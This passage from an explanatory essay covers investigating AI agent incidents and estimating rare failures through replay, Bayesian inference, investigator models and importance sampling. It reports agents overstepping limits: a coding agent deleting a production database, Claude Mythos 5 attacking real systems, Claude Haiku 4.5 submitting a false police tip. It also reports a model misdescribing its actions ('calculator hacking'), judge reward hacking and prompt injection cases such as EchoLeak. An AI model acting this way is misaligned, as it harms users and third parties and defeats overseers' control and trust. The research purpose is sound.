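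But OpenClaw doesn't save the assembled prompt. It builds each prompt from the conversation, descriptions of the available tools, notes about the user, long-term memory and files that define the assistant's personality. These files change over time, and the assistant edits some of them itself. An investigator who opens them a month later may find different text from what the model read during the incident.

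Investigators can recover some of the missing text. The transcript preserved a file's content whenever the assistant read or edited it, but not changes the user made directly. OpenClaw sometimes also keeps a list of the files it inserted into the prompt, with the number of characters from each. An investigator with several versions of a memory file could discard any version of the wrong length.

Partial records like these make inference much easier. Without them, an inverter has to find the whole prompt, which may be thousands of tokens long. An investigator with an OpenClaw transcript may know most of the prompt and only have to choose among, say, five versions of one file. They can run the assistant with each version and count how often the behavior appears.

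Even a complete prompt doesn't guarantee a repeat of the incident. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw might create a scheduled job or edit a file of recurring tasks, depending on its context. They attribute these differences to random sampling, small variations in the assembled prompt and changing responses from outside services. A single failed attempt to reproduce an incident therefore proves very little.

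### What companies keep and what the law requires

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say developers should keep activity logs of every component's inputs and outputs, system documentation with a change history, and details of the tools the agent used, including their state before and after the incident. To re-run the incident, investigators also need the exact model version and settings such as the temperature and random seed.

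EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could make the assistant reveal confidential data when it processed an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but the public advisories omit details of Copilot's defenses and how it processed the email. Outsiders know what type of prompt causes the leak, but Ezell and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't determine exactly why Copilot complied or whether the fix is adequate.

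Companies don't keep every record, partly for good reasons of privacy and cost. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep records for a default period and extend it when an incident needs further investigation, but this only helps if somebody notices the incident before the records are deleted.

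European law will eventually require more. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun's summary of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned (Article 12), and Article 19 covers keeping those logs. Providers must report serious incidents (Article 73), and organizations that use high-risk systems must tell the provider and the authorities about any serious incident they identify (Article 26).

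However, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by EU safety legislation. A chatbot that answers strangers on social media doesn't obviously belong to either group.

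A log of events may also leave out the state of the system at the time, which is what an investigator most needs. This state consists of the system's instructions, retrieved text, model version, tools and permissions. In *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish reconstructing this state from reconstructing what happened, and argue that an insurance claim needs both.

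In 2026, a coding agent reportedly deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS. Its instructions reportedly told it not to touch production, but it had found an access token with very broad permissions. Someone who knew only about the deletion would probably have ranked an instruction to delete among the most likely prompts. If the reports are accurate, that guess would have been wrong, and it would have missed the token, which was at least as important as anything in the prompt.

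### Replaying a failure

With good records, an investigator can test an explanation by replay, which means restoring an earlier state, changing one thing and running the system again. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to measure how well language models diagnose the failures of AI agents. The agents in its benchmark do office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and handling product recalls. The simulation is deterministic, so software can restore any earlier state exactly. The software checks that the restoration is exact by repeating every recorded action and comparing each result with the original, byte for byte.

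The test after a failure works as follows:

1. A language model reads the complete record of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step.
2. The software restores the state just before that step and carries out the replacement.
3. The original agent continues from there, five separate times.
4. The software restores the same state again, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue another five times. This is the placebo.
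5. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo.

The placebo matters because an agent that gets a second chance often succeeds without any help. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, those successes would have been credited to the diagnosis. With the placebo subtracted, the score was −0.6 points, about zero.

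The benchmark contains 62 failures, with an average of 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, at +51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 63. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the test doesn't establish which model is best. There were five failures that no model repaired.

In one failed run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the final check found the required email missing or incomplete. The models proposed quite different repairs:

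| Replacement | Successes after replacement | Successes after placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Looking up an order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Looking up another order at step 34 (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| A different refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Five runs on each side are too few for a firm conclusion about a single failure, because the standard error of its score can be as large as 32 points. The diagnosis can also change. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose all 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of cases, and the scores for individual failures differed by 21 points on average. Its overall score, which averages over the failures, changed by only 3.5 points. Someone investigating one incident has only a single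 score and needs many more replays. With 100 on each side, the standard error is at most 7 points.

### A repair that works and the original cause

Repairing the run at step 43 (the email) helped, and so did repairing it at step 34 (the first order lookup). As Canale and Soulis say, a successful repair therefore doesn't identify a unique cause. If an agent skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, an investigator can repair the run at either step. The payment is the visible error, but the agent made it because it hadn't read the policy.

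The same applies to prompts. Suppose an injected document told an agent to reveal a password, and adding "never reveal passwords" to the system prompt stops the leak on replay. The new rule is a good repair, but its absence doesn't explain what led the agent to reveal the password. Deleting the injected document is a better test of the cause because it removes something that was present in the incident. If the leak stops without the document but persists when the investigator deletes other passages of similar length, that is strong evidence that the document caused it.

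The effect of an edit can also depend on where the investigator makes it. Anthropic re-ran the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in the prompt, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic cautions that its replays were imperfect, because a Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses and the harmful behavior already in the transcript may have encouraged more of it.

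Anthropic had the complete transcripts of these attacks and still had to revise its explanation. In July 2026 it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, which is what they wrote in their reasoning. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased toward that belief. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the tool outputs one at a time, classified 79% as evidence of real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. Anthropic searched the training data for the source of this bias and found no single root cause.

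Replay is least informative when the behavior was a fluke. If a prompt leads to a threat once in 500 runs, the placebo avoids the threat 99.8% of the time, and no repair can improve on that by more than 0.2 percentage points. Canale and Soulis excluded flukes by keeping only failures that the agent repeated in most fresh attempts and seldom recovered from on replay.

### When the records are missing or disputed

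The placebo is still useful in that case, because it measures the likelihood of the behavior under the recorded prompt. A very low likelihood may mean that the record is incomplete. Suppose the logged prompt causes the threat 0.2% of the time, and there is a 1% prior chance that the log omits an injected document that would raise this rate to 40%. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0040 for an incomplete log and 0.99 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0020 for a complete one. By Bayes' rule, the log is then about twice as likely to be incomplete as complete.

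Someone may also have altered the records. Gruber and Hilgert point out that a tool call that appears in OpenClaw's runtime logs but not in the session transcript may indicate tampering. A company that holds the only copy of a log may also be a party to the dispute. In these cases an outsider can at least check whether the prompt the company disclosed would plausibly produce the behavior.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun include model inversion and experiments on a stand-in model among the methods for investigators with black-box access. They also consider it a serious gap that investigators have no established way to measure the uncertainty of a conclusion when they have examined only an approximation of the system involved. The calibration tests described earlier don't close this gap, because their invented incidents come from the same stand-in.

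The gap would be smaller if investigators could at least establish which version of the system produced the behavior. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behavior and the model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Without it, a regulator who tests a chatbot in December can't be sure it is the same version that caused harm in October.

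### Three possible causes of a leak

Suppose an agent has emailed a company's customer list to a stranger, and nobody kept the prompt. The investigators consider three explanations: a document containing injected instructions, a changed system prompt, and an ordinary request that went wrong. They estimate how common each situation is, then run a copy of the agent many times in each and count how often it leaks the list. This is the simplest form of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC).

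| Cause | Leaks per run | Prior A | Posterior A | Prior B | Posterior B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected document | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| Changed system prompt | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary request | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.945 | 0.21 |

With prior A, the products of prior and leak rate are 0.0200, 0.0050 and 0.0018. Dividing each by their total, 0.0268, gives the first set of posteriors, in which the injected document is clearly the most probable cause. Prior B makes injected documents ten times rarer. The first product falls to 0.0020, and the changed system prompt becomes the most probable cause, although the results of the runs are the same.

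The leak rates are uncertain too. The investigators may have tested a stand-in for the agent, and the real agent may resist injected documents much better, with a leak rate of 0.05 instead of 0.40. If so, under prior A, the probability would be 27% for the injected document and 54% for the changed system prompt. Investigators who thought the two rates equally plausible could use their average, 0.225, which puts the injected document at 62% but doesn't account for rates they hadn't considered.

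Investigators could learn more from a single surviving record than from thousands of extra runs. If a version history showed that nobody had changed the system prompt, the probability of an injected document would be 92% with prior A and 51% with prior B.

A fair report would begin with the relative likelihoods. In the investigators' tests, a leak was 4 times as likely with an injected document as with the changed system prompt, and 200 times as likely as with an ordinary request. If system prompt changes affected 5% of runs, an injected document was the most probable of the three causes as long as more than 1.25% of runs contained one. The investigators should add which model version they tested, how many runs they made and which causes they left out, such as poisoned training data. They shouldn't write that an injected document caused the leak, or give the 75% figure without stating the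 prior it depends on.

The certainty needed depends on the decision. Even a 22% chance of an injected document could justify scanning the company's files for hidden instructions, but a 56% chance that the changed system prompt was responsible would be a poor reason to dismiss the employee who changed it.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness statement about a real unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to the company's October report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of those pages had a police tip form. Anthropic had told the model not to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy anything, give personal details or send anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms.

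Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip, which explained the event, in its own test logs on 28 September. That was 72 days after the event, so a 30-day retention period would have erased the evidence.

Inference probably couldn't have replaced those logs. The police had a vague message from someone who claimed to remember a person "matching the description", although the website contained no description. A confused member of the public or a prankster with a chatbot could have written it. Few outsiders would have listed an AI company's test on random webpages as a candidate cause, and applying Bayes' rule can't identify a cause that isn't on the list.

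The logs don't show whether an explicit ban on submitting forms would have prevented the tip. Anthropic could test this with replay by running the model many times on a saved copy of the page, with and without the ban. The copy would need a dummy form, because nobody can restore a police department's website to its earlier state or send it hundreds of test messages.

### Grok and the unauthorized instruction

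In May 2025, Grok began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that the change bypassed the company's usual code review. The precise time suggests that xAI found the cause in a record of changes.

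Outsiders could have inferred part of this from Grok's public replies. Suppose they had taken a random sample of 200 replies to unrelated questions and found the topic in 20 of them. If Grok normally brought it up once in 10,000 such replies, they would have expected to find it in 0.02 replies on average. The users had asked about different things, so their messages couldn't explain the pattern. Something common to all the conversations must have changed, most likely the system prompt or the model. A random sample would also have avoided the bias of screenshots, which people share because they are strange.

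The replies couldn't have shown whether the change was unauthorized. An approved instruction with the same wording would have produced the same replies, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is one, however many replies an investigator collects. Only xAI's internal records could settle the question, and the public had to trust the company's account. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

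After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. This gives outside investigators a specific candidate prompt to test. They still need access to the same version of the model and evidence that the published prompt was in use when Grok wrote the reply they are investigating.

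## Red-teaming: one successful prompt or the probable ones

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem before anyone else runs into it. Like investigators, who start after something has gone wrong, red teams look for prompts that lead to a particular behavior. Some want any prompt that triggers it, even one that nobody would ever send, while others want to know which ordinary prompts trigger it and how often.

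### Why either aim can be the right one

A single working prompt proves that a model can fail, whatever prior over prompts is assumed. One prompt is also enough for an attacker, who will send it however unusual it is. If the harm is severe enough, developers will want to prevent it even if no ordinary user would ever cause it.

How often people send a prompt matters when developers decide what to fix first. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion messages a day. One strange prompt makes it give bad medical advice 99% of the time, but people send that prompt only once in a trillion messages. Ordinary questions about medication make up 10% of the traffic and lead to the same bad advice once in 100,000 replies. A red team that ranked prompts by success rate would put the strange prompt first, even though it would cause the failure only about once every three years, while the ordinary questions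 would cause it about 1,000 times a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that searches for prompts that trigger failures find some too rare to come up in practice, and also miss other failures by looking at the wrong kind of prompt or getting stuck. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Training an investigator model

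Li and colleagues train "investigator" models to find prompts that work. The training has four steps:

1. Run the target model on many prompts, swap the pairs, and train the investigator to write the prompt when given the reply, as in neural posterior estimation (NPE).
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each of a new set of replies. Compare these prompts in pairs and prefer the one that gives the reply a higher probability under the target model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of training on such comparisons, then makes the preferred prompts more likely.
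3. Train another investigator in the same way, but lower the score of any prompt that the earlier investigators would probably have suggested. Repeat this for several rounds.
4. Combine the rounds by picking one of the investigators at random whenever a new prompt is needed.

The third step, based on an optimization method called Frank-Wolfe, is there because DPO tends to settle on a single trick, such as asking the target model to repeat the reply. In each new round, the score of a prompt is

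log p(y|x) − λ log p_prev(x|y)

where p_prev is the probability that the combined earlier investigators would suggest the prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a "repeat after me" prompt produces the reply 90% of the time, but the earlier investigators suggest it half the time. Its score is −0.11 + 0.35 = 0.24. Another prompt produces the reply only 30% of the time, but the earlier investigators would suggest it once in a million attempts. Its score is −1.20 + 6.91 = 5.71, so the new round learns to write prompts like that one.

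### What the training aims at

The whole procedure approximately maximizes one objective. Write q(x|y) for the probability that the investigator suggests prompt x for reply y. The objective is

L = E[log p(y|x)] + β₁ H(q) − β₂ H(q, p)

where the average is over the investigator's own prompts. The first term rewards prompts that work. H(q), the entropy −E[log q(x|y)], rewards variety. H(q, p) is −E[log p(x)], which is large when the prompts look unnatural, and p(x) here comes from a language model. The weights β₁ and β₂ determine how much variety and naturalness count.

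If both weights are 1, the three terms combine into

L = E[log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log q(x|y)] = log p(y) − KL[q(x|y) ‖ p(x|y)]

The investigator can't change log p(y), and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals the posterior. The best investigator therefore suggests each prompt with its posterior probability. Statisticians call this variational inference.

The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in NPE, which matters when training doesn't reach the optimum. In the example of the chatbot that sent a threat, jailbreaks have a posterior probability of 53%. An investigator that suggested only jailbreaks would fall just 0.64 nats short of the maximum of L, but its loss in NPE would be infinite because it gave the other causes no probability. Variational training can therefore leave out a major explanation and still bring L close to its maximum.

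Li and colleagues didn't set the weights to 1. In their test with known prefixes, β₁ was 0.6 and β₂ was 0.1. Dividing the objective by β₁ gives

L / β₁ = E[(1/β₁) log p(y|x) + (β₂/β₁) log p(x) − log q(x|y)]

By the same argument as before, this is largest when

q(x|y) ∝ p(y|x)^(1/β₁) × p(x)^(β₂/β₁) = p(y|x)^1.67 × p(x)^0.17

Under Bayes' rule, a prompt that is ten times rarer than another has to be ten times as effective to be equally probable. With these weights, it only has to be 26% more effective (10^0.1 = 1.26). Treating each type of prompt in the chatbot example as a single prompt gives the following:

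| Prompt type | Posterior | Target with weights 0.6 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 8% | 0.005% |
| Villain role-play | 39% | 2.2% |
| Jailbreak | 53% | 97.8% |

This is a good choice for a search, which should focus on prompts that work. But someone investigating the threat would conclude that a jailbreak was almost certainly responsible, when the real probability was close to 50%.

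The final selection favors effective prompts even more. The investigator writes 25 prompts, and Li and colleagues keep the one that gives the reply the highest probability. Even a perfect posterior sampler would almost always have a jailbreak among its 25 draws, and this rule would select it.

An investigator could use the draws as candidates and reweight them by Bayes' rule. With weights of 0.6 and 0.1, however, ordinary requests would come up only about once in 20,000 draws, so a sample of 1,000 would nearly always miss them, and their estimated posterior probability would be zero.

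### Prompts that work better than the real ones

For the known-prefix test, Li and colleagues took 64-token passages of web text and had Llama 3.1 8B, without chat training, continue each one. The investigator was given only the continuation. It was first trained on a million other pairs, then with DPO and further rounds on 25,000 continuations. The table shows the results for 4,096 test cases. The scores are log-probabilities of the continuation, so closer to zero is better. Higher entropy means more varied prompts.

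| Stage | Average score | Best score per case | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped pairs only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO made the prompts more effective but cut their entropy by more than half. The later rounds restored the variety. The combined investigator's average score is the mean of the four rounds' scores, but its best prompts beat those of any single round, presumably because different strategies work for different texts.

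These scores measure how well a prompt works, not whether it resembles the original. One continuation describes the red panda and begins mid-sentence with "Long and 3-6 kg in weight", so the original prompt probably ended with the animal's length. After DPO, the investigator's prompt was a near copy of the continuation. That works because language models tend to repeat text in their context, but it is a poor guess at the original because few web pages repeat a whole passage almost word for word.

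Another test, using behaviors defined by a question and a desired answer, shows even more clearly that a prompt's effectiveness can't identify it as the original. The verifier's average log-probability for the desired answer was −0.70 with the investigator's prompts and −0.77 with the real prompts, so ranking candidates by this score would, on average, favor the investigator's prompts over the real ones.

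### Eliciting false beliefs and odd personalities

When the target is a description, such as a false belief, the investigator works in two stages. One model writes a reply that fits the description, and another writes a prompt for that reply. Training a single model to go directly from description to prompt worked no better than training on the swapped pairs alone.

Li and colleagues tested this on 3,600 false answers to common questions and 3,804 descriptions of abnormal behavior taken from a psychiatric manual. Within 25 attempts, the combined investigator elicited the false answer in 85.2% of cases and the abnormal behavior in 80.7%. An investigator trained on the swapped pairs alone reached 81.7% and 75.5%, so the later training added only 3.5 and 5.2 points. On harmful requests, the investigators succeeded nearly every time against the model they had trained on.

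Success within 25 attempts is a generous measure. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 7.3% chance would be enough to reach 85%. The attempts also come from a model trained to cause the behavior, so the figures provide almost no evidence of how often users would see it.

### From successes to a rate

A red team that wants to report how often its best prompt works has to test that prompt again after selecting it. Suppose the team tries 1,000 prompts ten times each, and every prompt triggers the behavior 5% of the time. By luck alone, the best prompt will probably succeed in three or four of its ten runs. In new runs, it would succeed about 5% of the time. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, takes explicit steps against this sort of circular analysis. It measures how 12 features of a model's situation change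 the rate of unauthorized behavior, using Bayesian regression to estimate the size of each effect.

Getting from a red team's results to the rate in real traffic requires importance sampling, which uses the same weights, p(x)/q(x), as the correction for prompts that a language model suggests. Here q(x) is the probability that the red team tries prompt x, and p(x) is how common that prompt is in real traffic. The estimated rate after N runs is

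(1/N) Σ bᵢ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where bᵢ is 1 if run i showed the behavior and 0 if it didn't. In the chatbot example, suppose the red team tries all three types of prompt equally often. With 3,000 runs, the expected results are:

| Prompt type | Runs | Threats | Weight, p/q | Weighted threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 1,000 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Villain role-play | 1,000 | 50 | 0.27 | 13.5 |
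| Jailbreak | 1,000 | 600 | 0.03 | 18.0 |
| Total | 3,000 | 651 | | 34.2 |

The raw success rate is 22%, but the correct rate is 34.2 / 3,000 = 0.0114. The weighted threats are in the same proportions as the posterior (8%, 39% and 53%), so we can estimate both how often threats occur and what usually causes them from one set of runs. The standard error is about 0.0011, compared with 0.0019 for 3,000 runs on ordinary traffic, so importance sampling is as good here as tripling the number of runs.

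The estimate fails when the red team leaves out a type of prompt that causes failures. If the team tried only jailbreaks, the estimate would be 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, about half the true rate, no matter how many runs it made. Rarely trying an important type of prompt is nearly as bad. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that the resulting huge weights can make an estimate collapse even when the proposals produce many failures.

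*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives the best proposal distribution as the probability of failure on a prompt times the prompt's prior, divided by the overall failure rate. This is the posterior over prompts given a failure. Inferring which prompts cause a failure would therefore also give the best proposals for measuring how often it happens, provided that each prompt either always fails or never does, or that the red team can calculate each prompt's failure rate exactly. In the chatbot example, each run is partly random, and drawing from the posterior would give the same standard error as sampling ordinary traffic. The best proposal distribution would then be proportional to the prior times the square root of the prompt's failure rate.

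The formula also contains the rate the red team is trying to find, so the paper approximates the formula in rounds, moving the proposals toward prompts that have caused failures so far. It also mixes in some draws from the original distribution to limit the weights. If a tenth of the draws come from there, no weight can exceed 10.

### Behaviors too rare to sample

Importance sampling needs at least a few failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested it on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In each event, a tiny transformer with one to four layers ranked a particular token first. The prompts came from artificial distributions with known probabilities, so more than four billion random samples could establish each event's true probability. With about 65,000 runs, importance sampling did better than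 extrapolating from the model's activations, and both did better than random sampling.

But for the rarest events, the search often found no prompt that worked, so it estimated their probability as zero. This is dangerous because a zero can be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reduced the problem by searching among activations instead of prompts. Their method had less bias than the older extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models. But the older method tended to overestimate, and it performed better when they penalized underestimates heavily, so auditors looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

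Another approach divides a rare event into less rare steps, much as ABC-SMC tightens its tolerance in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. Suppose 10% of prompts lead to replies above some length, 10% of those prompts lead to much longer replies, and 30% of that smaller group lead to replies past the limit. The overall probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. The method needs only the text of the replies, and as few as 200 runs. But its prompts are tokens selected by a random formula, and the estimates change substantially with the formula. Eshra and colleagues say the results shouldn't be read as rates in deployment.

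A bad reply may also be rare when the prompt is fixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights them by their probability under the original. This matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The rate for a single prompt is a likelihood in Bayes' rule, so an investigator with the model's weights could use this method to estimate small likelihoods. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and devotes more of its sampling to unfinished replies that seem to be heading toward the rare event.

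Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording can change a prompt's rate by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording of each question is not enough to estimate how a model will behave in use.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from small samples of prompts to large ones. They estimate how likely each prompt is to trigger the behavior and track how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 triggers the behavior 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. This tenfold increase in prompts has halved the logarithm of the probability. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the worst prompt in 10,000 will trigger the behavior 10% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 32%.

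In one set of tests, they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions with options such as seeking power. From a small sample of system prompts, they forecast how likely the model was to choose such an option under the worst prompt in a much larger set. These forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. The forecasts depend on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as the real ones.

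### Later investigator models

Investigator models have the same difficulty with rare behaviors. If a prompt produces a behavior once in 10,000 replies, nearly every training run fails and the investigator has nothing to learn from. Transluce, a nonprofit lab where several of Li's co-authors work, has since trained investigators that write realistic prompts and use a measure called the propensity bound. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes this as a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a given description. According to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the bound uses samples from a separate proposal model and gives the investigator a smoother reward.

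Jensen's inequality provides one way to construct such a bound. Suppose a proposal model r always writes replies that show the behavior. The rate for prompt x is then at least

exp(E[log p(y|x) − log r(y|x)])

with the average taken over the proposal model's replies. If those replies are 10 nats less probable under the target model, the rate is at least one in 22,000. A better prompt that narrows the gap to 8 nats raises the bound to one in 3,000. The investigator can learn from that improvement long before the behavior appears in ordinary samples.

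*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests investigators that work on their own with a set of tools. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it doesn't disclose when asked. Because the researchers implanted the behaviors, they can check whether the investigator found the right one. Finding a behavior is a different task from estimating how often users would encounter it.

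### Replaying real conversations

A developer can test a model on real conversations instead of inventing prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a different model write the next reply. Other models then checked the replies for 20 types of misbehavior, and the researchers compared the rates with those in real use.

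OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

The study also compared replayed conversations with prompts chosen because they had caused misbehavior before. Where the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and those prompts did so in 7. This is direct evidence that prompts selected for causing failures poorly predict how common failures will be. But the replays were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it.

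Keeping only the conversations in which the new reply misbehaves amounts to rejection ABC, with real traffic as the prior and a judge's label as the summary statistic. The remaining conversations are approximate draws from the posterior over prompts given that type of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues used them only to forecast rates and find new problems, but a company could also use them to explain a particular incident.

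The method can't measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. For such cases, the researchers suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for it afterwards, which is importance sampling again. OpenAI presents the replays as a supplement to red-teaming.

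### Whose prompts count as ordinary

Outsiders don't have ChatGPT's traffic, so they usually substitute WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the forecasts were still accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones.

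An error of that size can matter more when comparing causes. In the chatbot example, the odds of a jailbreak over role-play are only 4 to 3, so a prior that overstated the share of jailbreaks by a factor of 2.44 would raise those odds to more than 3 to 1.

How researchers clean the data also changes the prior. Li and colleagues trained some of their investigators on WildChat, using only the first message of each conversation. They dropped messages shorter than 128 characters or longer than 1,024, and removed near-duplicates because a few users had sent many similar prompts. These steps are sensible for training a search, but a prior built from the remaining 110,163 prompts would rule out a short question such as "Why do veins appear blue?" and would give a message sent by thousands of people the same weight as one sent by a single person. Their alternative, UltraChat, contains about a million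 prompts after filtering, but language models wrote them, so they give no direct information about what people ask.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes distort any estimated rate, and they do more harm in a search because it selects for whatever the judge accepts. Suppose a red team tests 10,000 prompts, one in 10,000 causes a real failure, and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000. The team should expect one real failure and ten false ones. If it then trains an investigator on all the flagged prompts, the investigator will mostly learn to find prompts that the judge wrongly flags. Li and colleagues report some of this "reward hacking".

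Even a judge that follows its instructions may count role-play as the target behavior. One target was the false belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a prompt in the voice of someone who had just been bitten, and the model played along. The reply fits the description, but it is fiction and doesn't show that the model holds the belief. Several of the prompts for abnormal behavior likewise asked the model to rewrite a text from the perspective of someone who can't throw things away, so a model that does this is following instructions.

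In benchmarks built with its testing tool Bloom, Anthropic counts a run as showing a behavior if the judge scores it at least 7 out of 10. Changing the cutoff to 6 or 8 could also change the rate for the same replies.

Importance sampling can magnify false alarms because ordinary prompts have the largest weights. If the judge in the chatbot example wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, it would flag about ten of the 1,000 ordinary requests. At a weight of 2.7 each, these would add 27 to the weighted total, nearly as much as all the real threats together. Including the false alarms from the other two types, the estimated rate would rise from 1.1% to 2.1%.

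If the red team knows the judge's false-alarm rate f and the share s of real cases that it catches, it can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

When the behavior is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's false-alarm rate. With a measured rate of 2.13% and a judge that catches every real threat, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% implies a true rate of 1.6%, and a false-alarm rate of 1.5% implies 0.6%. A more reliable approach would be to have people read the flagged replies, starting with those with the largest weights. In this example, they would need to read only about 11 replies to ordinary requests.

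The forecasts for ChatGPT have a related limitation, because Williams and colleagues used the same judges before and after each release. A judge that missed half of all cases would do so both times, and the forecast could still look accurate. The forecast errors therefore measure how well the method predicts the judges' labels, and the true rate of misbehavior could be higher or lower.
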